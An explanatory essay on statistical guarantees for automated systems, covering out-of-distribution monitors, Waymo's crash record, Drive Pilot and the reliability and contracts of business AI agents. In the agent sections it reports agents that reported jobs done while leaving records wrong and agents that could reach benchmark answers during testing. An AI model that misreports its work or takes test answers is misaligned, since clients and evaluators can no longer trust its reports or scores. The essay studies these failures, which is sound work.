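Better thresholds can't help if the scores are poor. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on familiar classes often lacks the information needed to recognise when an input belongs to none of them.

In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had learned the features that distinguish cats from trucks, and dogs share most of those features with cats.

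Confidence scores have a different problem, because a classifier can be unsure about a familiar image. A photograph of a desk with a computer on it may have two correct labels, so neither gets a high probability. When Li and colleagues tried to separate familiar images with several possible labels from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. They also tested 14 networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, and the confidence-based methods accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The 5% miss rate in the base-rate example is therefore optimistic for hard cases.

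The researchers examined several proposed remedies:

- Developers can train the classifier to be unsure about a collection of foreign images. This usually improved the detection of new classes, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images.
- They can add a class for "anything else". A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the foreign examples, recognised bottles and cans as foreign but failed on hamsters and mice.
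- They can measure how unsure the model is about its own weights, for example by training several copies and comparing their answers. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, and in one test, detection got worse with more data.
- They can use larger models trained on more images. This helps, but slowly. Even with one of the largest image models, a classifier that had seen labelled examples of the foreign images still fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set.

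The last test is strong because no real monitor would have those labelled examples. But it used the features of existing models, so it does not rule out a monitor with its own sensors or a separately trained model.

### When foreign images look more likely

A density model can still miss unfamiliar inputs, even though it learns what the training data look like as a whole and so seems to avoid these problems. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such models gave foreign images a higher likelihood than images from their own training distribution, so a monitor that flags unlikely inputs would let those foreign images through. In Li and colleagues' own tests on models trained on photographs of celebrities, fitting the photographs better did not consistently make the model better at detecting images of other things.

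One reason is that the most likely individual outcome can be very unusual. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody would expect to see it. A density model would assign that sequence a higher probability than any ordinary one.

Density also leaves out half of the comparison. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is foreign depends on this ratio:

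p(x | foreign) / p(x)

p(x) alone does not determine it. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same score, although foreign values are far more common around 2. Its AUROC works out at about 0.86. Flagging the highest values gives 0.92, but a developer would need to know that the foreign values tend to be higher.

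### What the impossibility proofs rule out

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves a series of results about this difficulty. With no restrictions on the data, no method that trains only on familiar data can approach the best achievable performance for every possible kind of foreign data as its training set grows. If the same input can come from either the familiar or the foreign source, the right decision depends on how common each source is, and the training data contain no information about that.

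Under some conditions, detection remains impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC, so a monitor can't avoid them just by ranking inputs and leaving the threshold for later. They also found that detection can work in some cases, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style, but concluded that people should not expect one method to work everywhere.

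Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that detection works reasonably well in practice, better than such theory suggests. They confirm that a lack of overlap is not enough by itself, but prove that detection becomes possible under fairly natural additional assumptions. One is that every foreign input lies more than some known distance τ from all familiar inputs. A monitor can then accept an input only if it is within τ of a training example. This rule never accepts a foreign input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows.

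Another sufficient assumption is that the density of either the familiar or the foreign data changes smoothly. In both cases, the familiar data must also lie within a region of limited size for a developer to state in advance how many training examples are needed. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks often have such properties.

A developer could therefore guarantee that the monitor will detect unfamiliar inputs that meet a stated assumption, and the client would have to judge whether its own inputs meet that assumption. The invoices affected by the tax reform would not meet it.

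### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

Guérin and colleagues think researchers should stop judging monitors by how well they recognise novelty. A monitor that recognises novelty perfectly still rejects unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well and accepts familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. The researchers compared six monitors in 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar data and found that very good novelty detection could give a false impression of safety. The monitor that was best at detecting novelty was not reliably the best at catching errors. Monitors also improved when developers left out the training examples that the model had misclassified, a technique that Dario and colleagues used for their error monitor.

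Errors are the better measure for a client, because a guarantee limits wrong results. But signs of novelty can still help catch errors. In the landing study, the image measures stopped all the errors caused by strong noise, while the monitor designed to detect errors missed most of them.

An unfamiliar input can also reveal a fault before anyone knows whether the outputs are wrong. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. They want developers to plan how they will respond to alarms, including what to do immediately, how to assess the effects and how to correct the problem.

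### Language models

Li and colleagues tested confidence-based monitors on BART, a language model much smaller than today's assistants. They had trained it to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and it was right 96% of the time on familiar data. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, the monitors also accepted more than 95% of the pairs from one unfamiliar collection and more than 92% from another. A monitor that accepted 95% of all pairs at random would have done about as well.

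The failure on QNLI is more serious than the one on SNLI. SNLI has the same task with sentences from another source, so the model could still answer correctly. In QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. None of the model's three labels fits that task, so the monitor should have rejected those pairs.

Unfamiliar inputs are much harder to define for a general-purpose assistant. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text and often don't disclose the contents, so a client can't compare its questions with the training data. A new question may also combine familiar words and topics in a way that no training text did. Guérin and colleagues similarly argue that, for images, only the training examples are unambiguously familiar.

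A client can instead compare new questions with the ones the developer used to measure the error rate. For the travel assistant, a batch test could easily detect the rise in visa questions, but it could not detect a change in the visa rules, because employees would keep asking the same questions.

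## Driverless cars and the evidence of miles driven

The landing studies tested their monitors on a few thousand images. Driverless taxis have produced far more evidence, because they have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. Their operator can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers, and nobody has to understand how the software works to check the comparison.

### How many miles a rare failure requires

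In the US, there are about 1.09 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. *Driving to Safety*, the research report by Kalra and Paddock behind this figure, concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

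"No worse than people" is also a modest claim. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error on a count of k rare events is roughly 1.96/√k. At the human death rate, driverless cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

Aviation targets are stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. The airliner target of one failure in a billion hours is ten times less strict, but testers would still have to run one unit for more than 340,000 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system meets it.

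Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, it would meet the ten-hour target after 23 fixes, but testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd fault to appear. Testing faster than real time helps only with slow systems. A system that receives one input a day could reach the target in 1.3 years if testers fed it ten inputs a second, but flight controls already process inputs at that rate in normal use.

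### Waymo's record

Fleets have grown much larger since RAND's calculation. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week and at that rate could cover 275 million in about 16 months. It operates the taxis it develops rather than selling the system to a client, so no contract promises a failure rate, but the company does publish its crash record.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It includes crashes that other people caused.

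| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The intervals assume that crashes are independent rare events and ignore uncertainty in the human crash rate. The interval for serious crashes is the widest because there were only three.

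Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their 2024 study of the first 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The reduction in injury crashes has barely changed since, although the mileage has grown 38-fold.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, nearly half of its total, while human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of only 48%. Careful driving offers less protection against being hit from behind, which may explain the smaller reduction, but Waymo does not publish who was at fault.

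Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault, because a liability insurer pays when its customer is responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers, adjusting for zip code. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with drivers of the newest cars. The 92% figure is based on two injury claims where 26 were expected, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 72% to 99%.

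The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, studied Waymo's crashes without the company's involvement. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers had to judge from each crash report whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 22% of 736 automated-vehicle crashes as police-reportable, including 64 involving driverless Waymos. If they had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been 36% instead of 68%. The injury result depends less on such judgments and agrees closely with Waymo's own finding.

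These results apply only to Waymo. Other companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, and its results also point to a reduction in intersection crashes. But a company's cars could have a good mix of crash types and still crash too often.

### Choosing the human drivers

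Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes.

Waymo and human drivers also report crashes differently. Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury to the federal regulator, while people don't report about a third of their injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the number of injury crashes expected from human drivers would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage on those measures.

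As with invoices and sepsis alerts, the unit being counted matters. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so a critic who compares its figure with the rate of 1.9 crashes makes human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

A high human rate can also make an ordinary result look impressive:

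| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Waymo had a higher injury rate in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but its reduction compared with human drivers was much larger in San Francisco because the human rate it used there is more than three times as high. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco. The two results don't contradict each other, because IIHS counted property-damage crashes as well as injury crashes and stopped at the end of 2024. Still, the gap is a good reason not to rely on an exact percentage for one city.

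Some critics object to the comparison with average drivers, who include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a different baseline, but Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate one. If careful drivers had half the injury crash rate of average ones, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. Waymo's advantage on injuries would disappear only if the human rate used in the comparison were more than five times too high.

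Empty cars may also lower the injury rate, since nobody inside them can be hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state are now driven without a passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, and empty seats don't protect pedestrians. Empty miles are therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference.

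More miles in the same places won't fill the gaps in this comparison. Waymo has not adjusted for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The record supports a claim about injuries on city streets in a few warm places, but it is little evidence of how safe the cars would be in a Minneapolis winter or on a freeway at night.

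### Why the record does not yet cover deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it does not have enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its 271 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. The Waymo was not at fault, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include the crash. With one fatal crash, the distance needed to support the same claim rises to about 435 million miles.

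Waymo will probably pass that mark within a year or so, though any further fatal crash would raise it again. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 42 years at 4 million miles a week.

The encouraging result for serious injuries includes deaths, but most of the 58 expected crashes would have been non-fatal, so a large reduction in the total doesn't establish a reduction in deaths. Waymo also has indirect evidence about deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cover only crashes that people caused, so they can't reveal fatal crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

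### School buses

US drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign to let children cross. In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a school bus with its sign out, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation the next month. Austin's school district then reported 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. In December Waymo issued a recall, which for software means formally declaring a safety defect and installing a new version. The district reported more violations after the recall, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

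None of these cases injured anyone, so the crash figures don't include them. Waymo's figure for the reduction in pedestrian injuries could be entirely correct even though its cars repeatedly made a mistake that endangers children. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and a fair comparison would need the number of violations per stopped bus encountered for both Waymo and human drivers, which the crash record doesn't contain.

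Unlike a human lapse, a software fault is also shared by every car running that version. If one driver passes a stopped school bus, a fine may deter that driver from doing it again, and the next driver may well stop. A thousand Waymos with the same fault will repeat it wherever the same situation occurs until the company finds a fix that works. For a school district, 19 violations with a common cause are therefore a reason to demand that the cars stay away at certain hours, whatever their average safety record.

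Earlier, in May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles for a different weakness, after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. It had already installed the fix by then. The fault had persisted even though such collisions are single-vehicle crashes, one of the types where Waymo does best, with two injury crashes against an expected 72.

### New software and new cities

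Waymo's headline figures combine all its driverless miles, whichever software and hardware the cars used. The company points out that dividing the data into smaller parts would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions, and that researchers also pool products when they study technologies such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many injuries Waymo has prevented so far, but it is a poor way to find out whether a recent update made the cars worse.

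Suppose a new version drove the last 16 million of the 271 million miles and had twice the usual rate of injury crashes. It would add about 11 crashes, raising the total from 183 to 194 and lowering the published reduction from 82% to 81%.

Looking at the new miles alone works much better for common outcomes than for rare ones. Over a month's 16 million miles, human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes, which is enough to show whether the new version still has far fewer. They would have only three or four serious ones, so if Waymo had none, that would be weak evidence that its rate of serious crashes was still low after the update.

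Comparing successive reports gives a rough idea of recent performance. Waymo (2026) had published totals for more than 220 million miles driven by the end of March. Subtracting those from the June totals leaves about 28 injury crashes over the latest 50 million miles or so, compared with about 160 expected for human drivers. That matches the long-run reduction. There were no new serious crashes in the totals, compared with about eight expected for human drivers, but Waymo's count may rise because it adds a crash to this category only after obtaining the police report.

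The same problem arises in a new city, where the roads and weather are different and there are fewer miles to judge from. In Atlanta, Waymo drove 8.6 million miles without a serious crash. Average human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and would have a 15% chance of having none. The distance was enough to show a large reduction in crashes causing any injury, with about 7 for Waymo compared with an expected 56 for human drivers.

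Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan whom Waymo quotes, considers the consistency across locations a strength of the evidence. It is, but five areas are a small sample for predicting the next one, as Epic's three test hospitals were. If each new city were an independent trial, five successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 45% chance of failure in the sixth. Waymo has much other evidence about a new city, including test drives there, so the 45% figure is not a forecast.

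Waymo relies on its safety case to fill this gap. The company groups possible hazards by source, such as the vehicle's hardware, its driving behaviour and the way the service operates, and sets acceptance criteria for each, which a new version must meet before it carries passengers. One test compares the software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a model driver who is sober and watching the road, a stricter baseline than the average driver. Waymo says it uses these procedures to decide whether a version is safe enough, and the crash record to check the procedures afterwards.

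The past miles then serve as evidence that versions which passed the same procedure turned out well, rather than as direct evidence that the new version is safe. The developer argues that the next version should turn out well too. This argument is sound as long as the procedure tests for the hazards that matter and the new city doesn't add others. The school bus violations are evidence against the argument, because the fault was present in software that had passed the procedure and in at least one version meant to correct it. Waymo has published its acceptance criteria, but it decides for itself whether a version meets them, and no federal regulator approves the version before it reaches the road.

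### Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz took nearly the opposite approach with Drive Pilot, which it sold to private customers in Germany from 2022 and later in California and Nevada. The system drives the car in slow motorway traffic while the person behind the wheel reads or watches a film. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver need not watch the road but must take over when asked. Waymo's taxis are Level 4 and never need a person in the driver's seat.

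Drive Pilot worked only in a very narrow range of conditions. In the US, it could be used only on approved freeways, at up to 40 miles an hour, in daylight and clear weather, with another vehicle ahead to follow. In Germany, the top speed was 60 kilometres an hour at first and 95 from 2025. The car checked many of these conditions using a map, cameras and sensors for rain and a wet road, and the system could not be switched on if they weren't met. When the conditions ended, the driver had ten seconds to take over, or about 180 metres at 40 miles an hour, before the car would brake to a stop.

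Mercedes said it would take responsibility for crashes the system caused within these limits, but it did not promise a maximum crash rate. As with the eye-screening system, the promise depended on proper use, so a driver who ignored a request to take over could still be liable. In Germany, the car owner's insurer normally compensates the victim first and may then seek the money from the manufacturer.

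The limits made the promise affordable, because a car following another at 40 miles an hour on a dry, well-marked road will rarely cause a large claim. They also made Drive Pilot less useful. It cost $2,500 a year in the US, so a commuter who spent 60 hours a year in qualifying traffic would have paid about $42 for each hour of free time. A driver in a rainy city would have paid more per hour.

Few people bought it. In July 2026 IIHS described Level 3 cars as "very rare". Low sales also prevent the developer from building a record like Waymo's. If 1,000 owners each used such a system for 60 hours a year at 25 miles an hour, together they would cover 1.5 million miles a year and need more than 180 years to reach RAND's 275 million.

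Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class in January 2026 after weak demand and high costs. It now promotes a system that also works on city streets, but the driver must supervise it at all times and remains responsible for the car.

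## AI agents sold to businesses and the contracts behind them

Mercedes took responsibility for crashes that Drive Pilot caused within its limits. Companies that sell AI agents to businesses rarely accept that much responsibility. For example, an online shop that uses an agent to change bookings or pay refunds normally bears the loss when the agent makes a mistake.

Test results for agents usually give an average success rate. A client also needs to know whether the agent fails on the same tasks each time, because if it does, the client can avoid giving it those tasks.

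### Two agents with the same success rate

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. It differs from pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Suppose testers run a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. They estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

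pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 18 successes in 20 runs, pass^8 comes to about 35%.

The table compares two imaginary agents that both succeed 90% of the time. The first has a 10% chance of failing each attempt, whatever the task. The second always fails on one task in ten and always succeeds on the rest.

| | Fails at random | Always fails on the same tasks |
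|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Eight successes in a row (pass^8) | 43% (0.9^8) | 90% |
| At least one success in two attempts (pass@2) | 99% | 90% |
| Success after removing the tasks that always fail | 90% | 100% |

A client can make the second agent dependable by finding the tasks it fails on and giving them to staff. This won't work for the first agent, whose failures aren't confined to particular tasks. Retrying would help it, but only if somebody notices the failure and the failed attempt did no damage, such as refunding the wrong customer.

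pass^k doesn't predict how many errors a client will see. If 1,000 different requests each arrive once, both agents get about 100 of them wrong. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore keeps success on a single attempt as a central measure, and separates variation between runs of one task from differences between tasks.

In the original τ-bench tests, a language model played the customer, and after each conversation the testers checked whether the company's database matched the correct result. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in one attempt. Its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task, was about 25%. If it had failed at random at the same rate on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than others.

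### Errors over long tasks

Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one error ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete 90% of 10-step tasks, 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of 50-step tasks, it would have to make no more than about one error in 5,000 steps.

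Real agents can do better than this because they sometimes notice and correct their errors. If the same agent corrected four out of five errors, its effective error rate would fall to 0.2% per step, and it would complete about 90% of 50-step tasks.

However, agents often fail to recover from errors. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated business tasks and sorted the failures by type. On average across 14 models, 80% of failures involved trouble with tools, such as a failed lookup that the agent didn't recover from. Some agents carried on as if the failed action had worked.

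Clients can't estimate an agent's reliability just by counting the steps in their tasks. Hotel and travel tasks needed 8.8 actions on average, twice as many as retail tasks, and the models' average success rate was lower, at 40% compared with 59%. But car insurance tasks needed only 4.7 actions and had the lowest success rate, 33%.

### What the Princeton researchers measured

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper by Princeton researchers, splits the four parts of reliability described in the first section into twelve measures. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 general research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers had dropped another 24 airline tasks because of known errors. They also reworded the instructions, changed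 the format of the data and made tools fail at random.

They measure the consistency of outcomes on a task with this formula, where p is the share of runs that succeed:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first imaginary agent above would score 0.64 and the second would score 1.

An agent that fails every time also scores 1 for outcome consistency, so a client has to read that score together with accuracy. On the airline tasks, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports 20.5% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.76 for that older model. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page reports 60.3% and 0.80. Accuracy nearly tripled while consistency hardly changed, but much of the older model's consistency came from tasks it always failed.

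Tool failures did not reduce GPT-5.2's accuracy, but rewording its instructions reduced it by about 13%. The confidence it reported after each task separated its successes from its failures with an AUROC of only 0.57. A client who sent staff the cases where the model was least confident would catch few more errors than one who picked cases at random.

A newer model can also be much more consistent on one kind of work than on another. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 shows 79.5% accuracy and an overall consistency score of 0.84 on one benchmark, but 62.8% accuracy and a consistency score of 0.61 on the other. The overall consistency score also reflects whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.

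The evidence is limited because there were only twenty-six airline tasks and the researchers used only one software setup per benchmark. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an audit also found that agents had been able to access the GAIA answers in a file and on websites that hosted copies. The researchers blocked this access before publishing the final results.

In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain how their conclusion that reliability lags behind accuracy could be wrong. Accuracy might rise so far that the pattern of the remaining errors stops mattering. For high-stakes work without supervision, they think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. They concede that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect slower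 progress because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found faster progress on a different task, diagnosing the causes of faults. The researchers ran a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, three times on each case. With Sol, the share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher, but the share solved on some runs and missed on others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Better models can therefore be more consistent, at least on some work. One agent using Luna solved 62%, 69% and 76% of cases on its three runs, so a buyer who compared two products on one run each could easily have chosen the worse one.

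### Results on current models

In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), Google researchers tested AI models, including the newest, on simple questions. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a rule for rearranging letters. Each model answered each question six times, without tools.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question, all correct | Four attempts at each of four related questions, all correct |
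|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's first two figures are almost equal, so nearly all its errors were on questions it got wrong every time. It resembles the second imaginary agent, which should help a client who wants to keep hard cases away from it.

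The hard cases are difficult to recognise. Among the 12 best models, failing one question was only a weak sign that the model would fail the other three in its group. In most groups where a model made any error, it answered three of the four questions correctly every time. A client who tests one version of a request can't assume a similar version will work, and can't easily write a rule to exclude the versions that fail.

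These figures probably overstate how often the models fail on ordinary simple questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People made mistakes too. Individual testers correctly answered 91% of the original questions in each group, even though the researchers had already removed those that fewer than three of four testers could solve. A client who is replacing staff with an agent should also measure how consistent the staff are.

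A model's settings can also affect its reliability. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, the last figure in its row fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. A supplier that reduces reasoning to save money could make the product less reliable without changing the model, so a guarantee should name the reasoning setting as well as the model version.

Agents that use tools do much worse. Li and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, built 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consultancy. An agent passed a task only if it made every required change to the company's records and no others. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

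| Model | One attempt | At least one success in 20 | All 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | – | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by only 9 points on a single attempt, but it completed nearly three times as many tasks on all 20 attempts. A client could give Claude Opus 5 the kinds of work it always got right and keep the rest for staff. Even then, 20 successes in a row on one task show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on that task is at most 14%. Newer models are now on sale and may do better.

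The client may also fail to notice the failures. Many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records. In about 10% of failures on average, the agent changed a record successfully but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting that the job was done. A client who counted only error messages or complaints would miss many of these failures.

### How businesses limit the damage

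Businesses mostly manage this risk by restricting their agents. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 16 had defined the agent's sequence of tasks in advance. In an insurance example, the agent always looks up the coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't change the order.

Other teams restrict what an agent can change. One team's agent investigates faults with read-only access, so it can write a report for an engineer but can't alter the live system. Others let agents make changes only in a separate copy of the system, where automated checks run before any change reaches the live one. About half of the agents in the survey mainly served the company's own employees, who can report a mistake more easily than a customer can.

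Some teams use a second model to score each answer and send the low-scoring ones to experts. They also check a random sample of the high-scoring answers for errors the second model missed.

Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, often from OpenAI or Anthropic. A business that buys an agent therefore often depends on two contracts: its own with the agent's supplier, and the supplier's with the company that runs the model. The supplier takes a risk if it promises its clients more than the model company promises it.

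### What the model suppliers promise

Strauss points out that businesses expect contractual guarantees of a cloud service's uptime, speed and data security, but accept "best effort" for an AI system's output.

In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft did not warrant that a model's output would be accurate. Google and Microsoft published uptime commitments for their cloud AI services and credited customers' bills if they missed them. OpenAI and Anthropic offered such commitments or targets only to customers on certain paid plans. All four agreed to defend business customers against some copyright claims over the output, on conditions such as the customer not deliberately using the service to infringe. They generally capped their liability at about what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months, with exceptions for some kinds of claim. Large customers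 can negotiate different terms, and suppliers often revise the standard ones, so a client needs to read the version it signs.

Suppose a shop pays $60,000 a year for a model, and its agent wrongly refunds $400,000. The shop would have difficulty proving a breach of contract, because the supplier never promised that the agent's decisions would be right. Even if the shop succeeded, a liability cap of one year's fees would leave it with a loss of $340,000.

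A supplier can promise uptime because it can measure downtime from its own logs and define it the same way for every customer. A promise of 99.9% uptime allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The supplier also controls the computers and can add spare ones. Service credits limit how much the supplier owes customers when it misses the target.

Whether an answer is correct depends on things the model supplier doesn't control, such as the client's refund rules, the quality of its records and the questions its customers ask. Someone has to check the answers to count the errors, and the supplier and the client may disagree about which answers were wrong. The loss from a wrong answer can range from nothing to the cost of a lawsuit, and a fault in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of clients at once.

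These are good reasons not to guarantee every answer for every client, but weaker reasons not to guarantee a measured error rate on one client's defined task, with a capped payout. A supplier could test its system on that task and price the risk, as IDx could with eye screening.

The company that deploys the system to customers carries most of the risk. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells startups that they are responsible for the outcome when a customer acts on wrong guidance from their AI. It warns that fines under US health-privacy law could exceed a startup's total funding before the startup knows there is a problem.

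### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can replace a model that a client has tested, even if the client changes nothing. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select questions for their test, but before they began the final evaluation, Google had withdrawn it and was redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A business whose software still requested the old model would have received answers from the new one.

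A replacement model may be better on average and still fail on tasks the old model handled, so the client has to repeat its tests.

Clients can watch for such changes by repeating a fixed test. *GardenBench* (2026) describes a set of tests that costs less than $50 to run, so that researchers can give a model the same prompts every day and look for drift. A client could do the same with its own tasks, although a small test will miss small changes. If an agent's success rate falls from 95% to 90%, a client that tests it on 100 tasks a day should expect about 10 failures instead of 5. A client that investigates whenever it sees 10 or more failures has about a 55% chance of catching the change on a given day. If the success rate were still 95%, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once a month.

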